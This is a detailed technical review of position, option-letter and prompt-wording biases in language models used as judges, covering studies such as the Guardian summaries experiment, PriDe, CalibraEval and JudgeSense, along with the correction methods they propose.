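A preference for longer answers can make a judge look consistent, because it favours the same answer in either order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* removes most of the effect of length before measuring position bias. Four open models summarised 200 science articles that the *Guardian* published between July and October 2025. Four judges then compared the summaries in all six pairings and in both orders, giving 1,200 pairs and 2,400 verdicts per judge.

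On the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons. The researchers then set a target length for each summary of 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words in each draft and gave the model the difference from the target, and the model rewrote the summary until it was within a tenth of the target. The average difference in length between the winning and losing summaries shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

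With length nearly equal and no tie option, the judges flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs. The researchers used two layouts:

```
Article first             Summaries first
Original Article          Summary A
Summary A                 Summary B
Summary B                 Original Article
```

The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the same slot twice.

| Judge | Article first: first slot | Article first: second slot | Summaries first: first slot | Summaries first: second slot |
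|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first slot when the article came first and the second slot when it came last. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, though in one of them by only a single point. A fixed preference for the letter A can't explain the reversal, because Summary A comes before Summary B in both layouts. Moving the article also changed how often the judges flipped, but neither layout was best for every judge. GPT-5-mini flipped on 27% of pairs with the article first and 49% with it last, while DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 53% to 33%.

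The pattern may not extend to other judges. *BayesJudge* also puts the source text before the two summaries, yet all three of its judges favoured the second slot, which is farther from the source. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on one. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-4o-mini, the only judge in both studies, favoured the second slot in both when the article came first. The layout matters, but a developer can't predict the favoured slot from the layout alone and has to measure it with the template they will use.

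The researchers in the *Guardian* study also ran identical prompts three times on 50 of the articles, with the summaries placed first. They had set the temperature to 0 where they could, which makes a model always take its most likely token. Verdicts still differed between two identical calls 12.8% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 14.9% for GPT-OSS-120b, the two judges that reason before answering, compared with 1.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 4.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-OSS-120b flipped on only about 24% of pairs in this layout, and its flips favoured the two slots almost equally, so chance may account for more than half of them. With the article first, its flips favoured the first slot by more than three to one, which chance would not produce.

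Flip rates were much steadier than individual verdicts. Under forced choice, no judge's flip rate changed by more than 5.3 points across the three passes. One pass is therefore enough to tell a judge that flips on a quarter of pairs from one that flips on half, but not to rank two judges whose rates are a few points apart.

### Letting the judge call a tie

A judge that must answer A or B has to pick one even when it finds no difference between them. *BayesJudge* includes a proof that forced choices can't reveal how often this happens. For example, a judge that picks A 60% of the time when forced to choose could equally well be one that, if allowed to declare ties, would never do so, or one that would declare a tie 50% of the time, pick A 30% of the time and pick B 20% of the time.

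The *Guardian* researchers repeated their test with an "Equal" option. They count a model's two verdicts as consistent if it picks the same answer in both orders or chooses Equal in both. They count the verdicts as disagreeing if the model picks the same slot in both orders, and so a different answer each time, or chooses Equal in only one order.

Adding the Equal option on its own raised total disagreement in six of the eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini picked the same slot in both orders on 12.8% of pairs, down from 27.1%, but it answered Equal in only one order on another 26.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever answered Equal, but the extra choice changed how it decided between A and B, and its flip rate with the article first rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

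The option worked when combined with what the researchers call reflection. The judge first writes a short analysis of each summary separately, covering factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then receives both summaries with both analyses and gives a verdict on each criterion. Because the judge writes each analysis before seeing the pair, the analyses can't depend on the order of the summaries and are reused when that order is reversed.

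| Judge and layout | One overall question, A or B | By criterion, neither aid | By criterion, Equal and reflection | Same winner twice with both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0 | 73.8 | 36.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 45.9 | 82.2 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1 | 40.3 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 48.6 | 49.9 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
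| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2 | 32.8 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 23.7 | 34.1 | 12.1 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2 | 40.3 | 18.1 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 32.7 | 37.5 | 13.0 | 29.2 |

The first three columns of figures show total disagreement, in percent. Adding both aids to criterion-by-criterion judging reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%, more than either aid alone did in every setting. But without the aids, judging by criterion produced more disagreement than the single overall question in seven of the eight settings. Compared with the single question, judging by criterion with both aids reduced disagreement by 21% to 66% in seven settings and increased it for GPT-4o-mini with the article first. This comparison is inexact because one column counts overall verdicts and the other counts verdicts on separate criteria.

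Much of the improvement also comes from ties. With both aids, the judges answered Equal in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner twice on only 9% to 29%. An evaluator who wants to avoid false distinctions may accept that, but a developer who needs one answer to show or a preference label to train on gets a consistent winner in fewer than a third of cases. The remaining choices aren't always free of bias either. When GPT-4o-mini picked A or B in both orders, it picked the same slot, and therefore a different answer, 42% to 51% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen at random.

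### Rates with different definitions

Current models still show the effect. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of answers that contain an advertisement. Both versions in a pair give the same answer and advertise the same product, but the advertisement appears in a different place. The judges answered six questions about each pair, such as which version reads more smoothly, and could call a tie.

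Ai and colleagues measured swap error, which counts every verdict that doesn't carry over correctly to the other order, including a tie that becomes a preference. It averaged 31.4% across judges and questions, ranging from 24.4% for Grok 4.1 to 44.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When asked which version they preferred overall, the judges called a tie less than 5% of the time, so most errors on that question are changes in which version the judge preferred. GPT-5.4 had an error of 13% when the advertisement carried a "Sponsored" label and 23% when it didn't. Six of the eight judges leaned towards the second slot on this question, Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first, and GPT-5.4 had no clear lean. Each order was run only once, so these figures include any variation that would occur between identical calls.

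The 31% here can't be compared with the 24% to 53% for summaries, or with the 35% of pairs on which GPT-4 was inconsistent in 2023, because the definitions differ too much.

| Source | Verdicts allowed | What counts as disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A, B or tie | Any inconsistent result | 35% to 75% of pairs |
| Shi and colleagues | A or B, with a tie on one benchmark | A different winner after the swap | 18% to 43% of pairs on MT-Bench |
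| *Guardian* summaries, forced choice | A or B | Same slot twice | 24% to 53% of pairs |
| *Guardian* summaries, Equal allowed | A, B or Equal | Same slot twice, or Equal in one order | 31% to 70% of pairs |
| Ai and colleagues | A, B or tie | Any change of verdict | 24% to 44% of verdicts, by judge |
| *BayesJudge* | A, B or tie | Same slot twice | 106, 300 and 795 pairs |

*BayesJudge* also gives percentages, but they are shares of only the pairs whose verdicts depended on the order. The 87% figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the second slot is a share of 908 such pairs. If the counts come from the 1,000 pairs in the paper's main experiments, the flip rates were about 11% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30% for GPT-4o-mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

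### How much the quality gap matters

Shi and colleagues found that every judge was more consistent when one model was clearly better than its opponent, as the log-odds model above predicts. In a regression on both benchmarks, leaving out the quality gap raised the unexplained variation in consistency by 13%, compared with 34% for the judge's identity and 2% for the task. Length made almost no difference.

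*Guardian* looked for a similar pattern and barely found one. It compared the two summaries in each pair using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect a text's meaning. The average similarity was 0.876 for flipped pairs and 0.868 for stable ones, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. A comparison of the sentences' grammatical and logical structure gave 0.375 and 0.371, respectively.

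One possible explanation is that these pairs were all too close in quality for the gap to matter. Shi and colleagues compared Vicuna-13B with models ranging from weak early chatbots to GPT-4, whereas the *Guardian* summaries came from four strong models, covered the same articles and had nearly the same length. Zheng and colleagues' results offer a rough check on the effect of such a narrow range. On MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of pairs when both answers came from GPT-3.5, and on 82% in Shi and colleagues' wider range of opponents. Consistency was lower in the narrower range, as expected, though the model versions and the treatment of ties may differ between the two studies.

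A narrow range can't be the whole explanation. If every gap had been tiny compared with the slot preference, reversing the order would have changed the judges' choice of winner on almost every pair, but they kept the same winner on 47% to 76% of pairs. Unless chance or a slot preference that varies between pairs fully explains which choices changed, the gaps in the judges' assessments must have been larger for some pairs than for others, and the similarity scores hardly reflected that variation.

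That is plausible, because textual similarity doesn't measure quality. Two summaries can be nearly identical except for one false number, or they can select different facts and be equally good. With both aids in use, the median disagreement was 42.7% on informativeness and 4.0% on fluency, so the difficulty was mostly in weighing which facts each summary had kept. A single similarity score for the whole text provides little information about those facts.

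The average also obscures a weak link between similarity and flipping. In the three settings with the most flips, flipped pairs had a similarity of 0.880 and stable ones 0.860 to 0.863. In the other five, the difference was under 0.01, and sometimes the stable pairs were more similar. Pairs that received Equal in both orders also had a higher similarity (0.893) than pairs that received A or B both times (0.865).

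Part of the link between consistency and Shi and colleagues' measure of the quality gap is arithmetic. They calculate the gap from the judge's own verdicts, as the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, and count each inconsistent pair as half a win. If a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs, the other 40% contribute 20 points to the win rate. The win rate must then lie between 20% and 80%, so the gap can't exceed 30 points. Low consistency therefore keeps the measured gap small, even if the answers differ greatly in quality.

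The two studies don't contradict each other. The quality gap probably matters, but less than Shi and colleagues' curves suggest, and text similarity is a poor stand-in for it. Human ratings of the same pairs, across a wide range of quality, would settle the size of the effect. Candidates sampled from one model tend to be close in quality, so a flip rate measured on answers from very different models will probably be too low for self-scoring.

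### Consistent verdicts that are wrong

The order of two summaries can't change which one is better. If a judge names a different winner after the swap, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, and nobody needs to know the right answer to say so. This also puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose one answer in every pair really is better and the judge must choose. Each flipped pair then contributes one right and one wrong verdict, so over both orders:

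accuracy = (1 − f) × a + f / 2

Here f is the flip rate and a is the judge's accuracy on the pairs where it didn't flip. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a flip rate of 53% when the article came first, so it could be right at most 73% of the time in that layout, even if all its consistent verdicts were correct. A flip rate of zero sets no such limit, because accuracy then equals a, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

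In Zheng and colleagues' data, some errors persisted after the swap. GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten maths questions in both orders and accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20 runs, so it must have done so in both orders on at least four questions. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency on the MT-Bench pairs from 65.0% to 77.5%, but the researchers warned that this might not make it more accurate.

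Ai and colleagues compared the judges' consistency directly with their agreement with human judgments. When the advertisement had no label, Grok 4.1 had a swap error of 26% and Mistral Large 3 had one of 42%, yet Grok matched the human verdict 47.5% of the time and Mistral 48.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Most judges also shared a preference for where the advertisement appeared within an answer, which swapping the order of the answers could not remove. Readers liked an unlabelled advertisement best late in the answer, but seven of the eight judges favoured the very end.

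In the *Guardian* study, the verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were largely consistent with one another. When a judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairings of three summaries, at most 1.7% of the results were circular, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. This rules out random choice among the stable verdicts, but a judge with one steady mistaken preference would also produce no circular results. Because the study has no human verdicts, it can't show whether Equal and reflection made the judges more accurate.

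Most of the judges in these experiments scored other models' answers. The exceptions were GPT-3.5, which judged two of its own answers in the MT-Bench test, and GPT-OSS-120b, which was both a summariser and a judge in the *Guardian* study. GPT-OSS-120b gave its own summaries a win rate within 1.5 points of what the other three judges gave them. Its flip rates cover all six pairings, three of which didn't include its own summaries, so they don't show whether order affects it differently when it judges its own work.

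## Experiments that separate the option letter from its position

Swapping the candidates can't show whether a judge favours the first slot or the letter A. It can still cancel both effects, because each candidate comes first and is labelled A in exactly one of the two runs.

### Four arrangements of two slots and two letters

The bonus b in the additive model can be split into p, the advantage of the first slot, and t, the advantage of the letter A. Two slots and two letters allow four arrangements of the candidates X and Y, which Li and colleagues number from 0 to 3 in CalibraEval. The last column gives the log-odds that X wins if the effects are additive.

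| Arrangement | First slot | Second slot | Log-odds that X wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the original | A: X | B: Y | s + p + t |
| 1, candidates change slots and keep their letters | B: Y | A: X | s − p + t |
| 2, candidate swap | A: Y | B: X | s − p − t |
| 3, identifier swap | B: X | A: Y | s + p − t |

The average of arrangements 0 and 2 is s, the average of 0 and 3 is s + p, and the average of 0 and 1 is s + t. Three arrangements are enough to calculate s, p and t. The fourth tests the additive assumption, because if it holds, 0 and 2 should have the same total as 1 and 3.

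The answer about the density of ice scored 0.77 in arrangement 0 and 0.40 in arrangement 2, which gave a combined bonus of 0.81. An identifier swap keeps this answer in the first slot but gives it the letter B. It should score 0.77 again if the slot caused the whole bonus, and 0.40 if the letter did.

A small combined bonus can also result from two large ones with opposite signs. If p = 1 and t = −1, a candidate swap shows no bias, but an identifier swap changes the log-odds by 2. A developer who then replaces A and B with other symbols may lose the letter effect that was offsetting the slot effect.

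### Letters or slots

The best-known attempt to find the cause is *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), a different group from the MT-Bench researchers. It tested 20 models on three multiple-choice exam benchmarks rather than on judging tasks. Moving every correct answer to option A raised Llama-30B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

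Each of these moves changed the position and the letter together, so the researchers ran two more tests. They measured bias as the standard deviation of recall across letters. A letter's recall is the share of questions the model gets right among those whose correct answer has that letter. The standard deviation is zero if the model does equally well for every letter.

The first test scrambled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter then appeared in every position, which should even out any effect of position on a letter's recall. GPT-3.5-turbo's spread in recall on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 5.1 points. When the second test removed the letters, the spread fell to 1.0 points. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the letter is a primary cause of the bias, while position has a less regular effect that depends on the model and the task.

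Removing the option letters did not always reduce bias. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B remained clearly biased, and two Llama-2 models became slightly more biased on two of the three exams. The researchers suggest that the effects of position and letter may have been offsetting each other. Removing the letters also changed how the models answered. GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the options' text. Some of the reduction in bias may therefore come from the new way of answering.

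In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) repeated the scrambling test on exam questions with eleven models, moving each option along with its letter. The change in spread varied so much between models that the researchers call the test inconclusive. They also replaced the letters with familiar symbols ($, &, #, @) and with rare ones that have no natural order, such as § and a Cyrillic letter. Accuracy fell for every model, and most became more biased. Shuffling the rare symbols, or the answers they labelled, changed the bias unpredictably.

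Some of that unpredictability may be noise. The experiment that shuffled rare symbols used only three subjects of about 100 questions each, or about 75 questions per letter. At 40% accuracy, the standard error of each letter's recall is nearly 6 points.

Neither group measured how much of the bias comes from the letter and how much from the position, and the proportions seem to differ between models. For judges, the *Guardian* summaries are separate evidence that position matters, because moving the article reversed DeepSeek-V3.1's preference while the letters stayed in place.

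### Estimating a preference for each letter

A developer can correct the bias without knowing whether the letter or its position causes it, as long as the template always puts A first. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues' method, PriDe, estimates one preference for each letter in its usual position, and they acknowledge that this estimate includes the position's effect.

The method assumes that a letter's probability is proportional to the product of two terms: the model's prior preference for the letter, and its belief in the option that the letter marks. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as in the additive model. The procedure has four steps and doesn't need the correct answers:

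1. Take a small sample of questions, such as 5%. Run each one with the options rotated and the letters fixed, so that every option appears under every letter once.
2. Average each letter's log-probability over the rotations. The options contribute equally to every letter's average, so any difference between the averages comes from the prior. Exponentiate and normalise to get the prior for that question.
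3. Average the priors over the sample.
4. Run each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and normalise again.

Suppose the ice pair is the whole sample. The letter A had a probability of 0.77 in one run and 0.60 in the other, and B had 0.23 and 0.40. Averaging the logarithms and normalising gives a prior of 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B. If the judge then gives A a probability of 0.60 on a new pair, the correction reduces it to 0.40, so the corrected choice is B.

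With a 5% sample, PriDe needs an average of 1.15 calls per four-option question, compared with 4 for full rotation. For pairs, it needs 1.05 calls instead of 2. The estimated priors were stable for samples of 2% to 20% and transferred reasonably well between subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different.

PriDe mostly changed answers the model had little confidence in, usually to the model's second choice. Full rotation also changed confident answers. One reason may be that a single prior, like a single b per judge, can't account for a bonus that varies from question to question.

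### Learning a correction curve

Li and colleagues object that a model's probability for an option may not be the product of its preference for the letter and its belief in the answer. Their method, CalibraEval, learns a curve that converts a judge model's probability for A into a corrected one, without assuming a formula for the bias. They developed and tested it on judging tasks.

The software runs a sample of pairs in arrangements 0, 1 and 2. Call the probabilities of the letter A in these runs a₀, a₁ and a₂. A marks the same answer in arrangements 0 and 1, so the corrected values should be equal. In arrangement 2 it marks the other answer, so the corrected values for 0 and 2 should add up to 1. The software looks for the curve that minimises this sum over the sample:

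[g(a₀) + g(a₂) − 1]² + [g(a₀) − g(a₁)]² − λ[g(a₀) − g(a₂)]²

A curve that returned 0.5 for everything would satisfy both conditions but be useless. The last term, with λ set to 0.5, prevents this by rewarding curves that separate the two answers.

The curve must also preserve order, so that a higher probability for A never becomes a lower one. To ensure this, the software sorts all the observed probabilities, adds 0 and 1 at the ends, and gives each point z_k a positive step e^(d_k). The corrected value is the share of the steps up to that point:

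g(z_k) = (e^(d₀) + … + e^(d_k)) / (e^(d₀) + … + e^(d_M))

Gradient descent adjusts the numbers d₀ to d_M, and a second fit extends the result to values between the points. After that, a new pair needs only one call.

This approach corrects a letter bias better than a slot bias. If t = 1 and p = 0, a curve that lowers A's log-odds by 1 meets both conditions exactly, turning a probability of 0.73 into 0.50. With a pure slot bias, the log-odds of A for the same pair are s + p in arrangement 0 and s − p in arrangement 1. No strictly increasing curve can map both to the same value, so the fit can only meet the conditions approximately.

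Li and colleagues tested six judges on three sets of answer pairs. The table gives the average Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much the verdicts from the different arrangements agree. A value of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | No correction | Instruction to avoid bias | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.2 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
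| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 15.9 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 35.0 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

CalibraEval was the best correction for every judge, but choosing a better judge made far more difference than correcting a weak one. The four weaker judges gained 4 to 8 points, which left them more than 30 points behind an uncorrected GPT-4o. Telling the judge to avoid bias reduced agreement for five of the six judges.

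Balance between the two letters improved more than accuracy did. On RewardBench, one of the three sets, the spread in ChatGPT's recall across the two letters fell from 16.8 to 5.5 points, while its accuracy rose only from 65.3% to 67.1%. Most of its errors remained, but they were divided more evenly between the letters.

The researchers also fitted the curve with each condition alone. For ChatGPT, the condition on arrangements 0 and 2 reduced the spread to 10.3, and the one on 0 and 1 reduced it to 8.6. For Qwen-72B, the first condition did slightly better. Li and colleagues attribute gains from the first condition to letter bias and those from the second to slot bias. But each candidate changes both its slot and its letter between arrangements 0 and 2, so a gain from the first condition could come from either bias.

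In the main tests, the software fitted the curve on the whole test set, which took three calls per pair, more than a full candidate swap requires. Fitting it on a 10% sample kept over 85% of the improvement for ChatGPT and would take about 1.2 calls per pair.

### Giving every option the same mark

Another way to deal with letter bias is to replace the letters with one shared marker. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, put a dash before every option and had the model write out its choice in full. A small embedding model then matched the text to the nearest option. They tested 13 open models on five exam benchmarks, moving the correct answer through every slot and measuring how much accuracy varied. On average, the variance was a third of what it was with letters, but on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it was almost unchanged.

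Most of these tests also moved the correct answers in the prompt's five worked examples, so a model could score well by copying the pattern. Only GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, kept the examples the same, and its variance fell by about half. That result is the best indication of how much the new format reduces letter and slot bias.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the dashes from the effect of writing out the answer. They made up questions from random words and chose the correct options at random, so a model without clues should score 25%. With letters and examples that followed a pattern, some models scored above 95%. When the models wrote out the option but the letters stayed, six of the 13 averaged close to 25%. Adding dashes raised that number to eight. Nowak and colleagues conclude that how a model answers matters more than how the options are marked,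 which supports the doubt about the GPT-3.5-turbo result. *Look at the Text* (2024) had already pointed out that research on letter preferences relied on first-token probabilities and had not tested the answers models write.

Writing out the choice is practical for exam options of a few words. A judge comparing two long answers would have to repeat one of them in full, which takes far more compute than a second call that produces one letter.

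*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) tested labels and order separately with Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU. It measured how unevenly the model chose among the four slots, using a divergence that is zero when the choices are even.

| Condition | Unevenness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, original order | 0.0191 | 67.6% |
| No labels, original order | 0.0101 | 67.1% |
| Labels, random order | 0.0033 | 64.6% |
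| No labels, random order | 0.0018 | 23.8% |

The researchers take the final drop in accuracy as a sign that the model had relied on shortcuts. That is hard to believe, because neither change alone lowered accuracy by more than 3 points, and 23.8% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A failure to match the model's replies to the shuffled, unlabelled options could produce the same figure. Such a failure would also make the model's choices look evenly spread, so the last row is weak evidence about bias.

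SCOPE replaces the labels with identical marks and measures slot preferences by asking the model thousands of times to choose between meaningless options. It then places the correct answer more often in the slots that the model rarely picks. This overcorrects. If a model guesses the first of two slots 80% of the time, the correct answer goes there only 20% of the time, and guessing succeeds in 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, compared with 50% under a random order. The method also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it can't help a model score its own candidates.

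Removing the letters can even strengthen a slot preference. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions, including the options and the correct answer, rather than taking an exam or judging answers. When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answers shifted towards the first slot across models. This may not carry over to judges, since a model writing options may put the correct one down first.

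### Swapping True and False

The letter problem also affects pointwise self-scoring, because the True/False format from Kadavath and colleagues always puts True first, under "(A)". To correct for this, a developer can run the prompt a second time with the two words exchanged:

```
Run 1    (A) True     (B) False
Run 2    (A) False    (B) True
```

The score is the average probability of True across the two runs. If A gets 0.70 in the first run and 0.45 in the second, the probabilities of True are 0.70 and 0.55, and the score is 0.625. If the prompt contains worked examples, their options need to be swapped too. Otherwise the model may copy the letters in the examples, as the models in the random-word test did.

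Whether the second call is worthwhile depends on how the developer uses the score. In best-of-N selection, the swap can change which candidate wins if the bonus varies between candidates, for example with their length, but not if the bonus is the same for all of them. When the developer accepts every answer above a threshold, the swap matters even if the bonus is uniform, because a bonus of only 0.3 in log-odds raises a score of 0.50, which is typical without worked examples, to 0.57.

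The exchange leaves a preference for the word "True" untouched, because that preference moves with the word.

### Letter probabilities for a model's own tool calls

Alazraki and Rei (2024), in *Meta-Reasoning Improves Tool Use in Large Language Models*, corrected letter bias in a model that chose among its own candidates. Their system, TECTON, uses Llama 3 8B to solve maths problems with tools such as addition and multiplication. The model uses a specially trained output layer to propose several tool calls for each line of the solution. TECTON then switches that layer off and presents up to four of the calls, marked with letters, to the original model. It selects the call whose letter the model gives the highest probability.

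Without a correction, the model gave the highest probability to the same letter in most cases. Alazraki and Rei therefore ran validation examples with the options in every possible order and the letters fixed, and averaged each letter's probability. They did this separately for lists of two, three and four options. The corrected score of letter i in a list of n is:

corrected score = pᵢ + 1/n − Bᵢ

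Here pᵢ is the letter's probability for the current list, and Bᵢ is the average of that probability over the validation examples. With four options, this takes 24 calls per validation example, but only one call per choice afterwards.

TECTON subtracts the estimated bias, while PriDe divides by it. With two options and the same bias estimate, both methods pick the same winner, because A wins whenever its probability exceeds its average. The size of TECTON's score is less reliable. If A averages 0.7, which is 0.2 above an even split, and gets 0.1 on a new pair, its corrected score is −0.1, which can't serve as a probability or a soft preference label.

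| Test set | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| FuncQA, one operation | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| FuncQA, several operations | 8.8% | 17.6% |
| GSM8K-XL | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| ASDiv-XL | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| MAWPS-XL | 75.0% | 76.9% |
| SVAMP-XL | 61.9% | 62.2% |

The correction raised accuracy on all six sets of maths problems. On four of them it added between 0.3 and 1.9 points. The gains on the two FuncQA sets were larger, but they are less certain than they look. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 60 and 68 problems, so the gains would be five and six problems.

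## What a fixed prompt template does to the scores

Candidate swaps, PriDe and TECTON's correction all assume that the rest of the prompt stays the same. With a fixed template, the model also scores every candidate using the same question, and other people can repeat the run.

Repeated runs of the same prompt won't match perfectly. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran identical prompts five times at near-zero temperature, and the verdicts matched 89.8% of the time. Averaging more runs reduces these random differences, but it doesn't reduce a bias in the template, which is the same in every run.

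### An error that every score shares

Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 10 and the developer accepts any answer that scores at least 7. The table shows the scores of four answers under a neutral template, a lenient one that adds a point to every score, and a strict one that subtracts a point.

| Answer | Neutral | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Q | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| R | 6 | 7 | 5 |
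| S | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Accepted | P, Q | P, Q, R | P |

As with a uniform bonus for one letter, the ranking stays the same, and best-of-N selection returns P with any of the templates. A training reward that subtracts the group's average doesn't change either, because the average shifts by the same amount as each score. But the number of accepted answers ranges from one to three depending on the template, and R would still pass if the lenient template were run ten times. The developer can set the threshold by running the template they plan to use on answers that people have checked for quality, and has to set it again whenever the template changes.

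An offset preserves the ranking only if it is the same for every answer and doesn't push any score past the end of the scale. Under the lenient template, answers that deserve 9 and 10 both score 10 because the scale stops there.

In pairwise scoring, adding a point to both candidates doesn't change the gap s between them. The template's constant error is the bonus b it gives to one slot, which depends partly on layout. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, moving the article within the prompt changed which slot some judges favoured. Swapping cancels b, but it doesn't remove any effect the wording has on s.

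### How much the wording matters

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items from datasets with human labels. Each judge received each item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under another with the same meaning. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers took the rate at which verdicts agreed across the two wordings and subtracted the rate at which they agreed when the prompt was identical.

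| Task | Possible verdicts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Checking a statement | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | A or B | −4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | A or B | −3.4 points |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from its 1-to-5 scale, which has more possible ratings to move between. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points.

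The subtraction understates the effect for noisy judges. If p_k and q_k are the probabilities of verdict k under the two wordings, the expected result for one item is:

−½ × Σ (p_k − q_k)²

A judge that always answers yes to one wording and no to the other contributes −1, but a judge that answers yes 60% of the time to one and 40% to the other contributes only −0.04, although its more likely verdict has also changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore set aside 11 results in which a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. When they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside agent software instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the apparent drop from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4.

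Subasic and colleagues found larger effects when they gave five judges an original prompt and four paraphrases of it, across 12 datasets. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.89 for identical runs, but it averaged between 0.34 and 0.47, depending on the judge, when the wording varied. People who rated answers under the same wordings reached 0.80. Repeating one prompt at a temperature of 0.7 gave 0.39, so rewording changed the verdicts about as much as sampling at that temperature did.

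The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because Subasic and colleagues compared five wordings instead of two, corrected for chance agreement and included ten-point scales. Their measure also counts a uniform one-point shift as disagreement on every answer, even though it leaves the ranking intact. This may explain why ratings from 1 to 10 had one of the lowest average agreements, at 0.28, yet all five wordings ranked four models identically on one set of dialogues. Correctness ratings on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, had some of the highest agreement, but the models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o finished anywhere from first to third. The models may have been so close on that task that small changes reordered them.

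None of the wordings was clearly the right one to use as the fixed template. On three datasets with human ratings, the best of the five wordings had a correlation with those ratings at most 0.02 higher than the original prompt's.

The effect can also be modest. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a Qwen judge kept 275 of 299 verdicts (92.0%) after a change to its system prompt. Its agreement with other judge models was lower, at 77% to 90%. Repeating a prompt doesn't necessarily remove the effect of its wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an experiment by Yagubyan, who ran each evaluation 50 times with two judges and found that switching to an equivalent template changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

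### Constitutional AI's feedback prompt

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, built an early system around a fixed template and deliberately varied one line of it. They first had a model criticise and revise its own answers to harmful requests, then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts, and another model compared them. This judge was usually a pretrained model without the fine-tuning, so it was a close relative of the writer and not an exact copy. Its prompt had this layout:

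```
Consider the following conversation between a human and an assistant:
[the conversation so far]
[one of 16 principles]
Options:
(A) [one response]
(B) [the other response]
The answer is:
```

A few worked examples in the same format came before the question. The researchers normalised the log-probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" and used them as soft preference labels. They trained a preference model, which scores a single response, on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Its score was the reward in reinforcement learning. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

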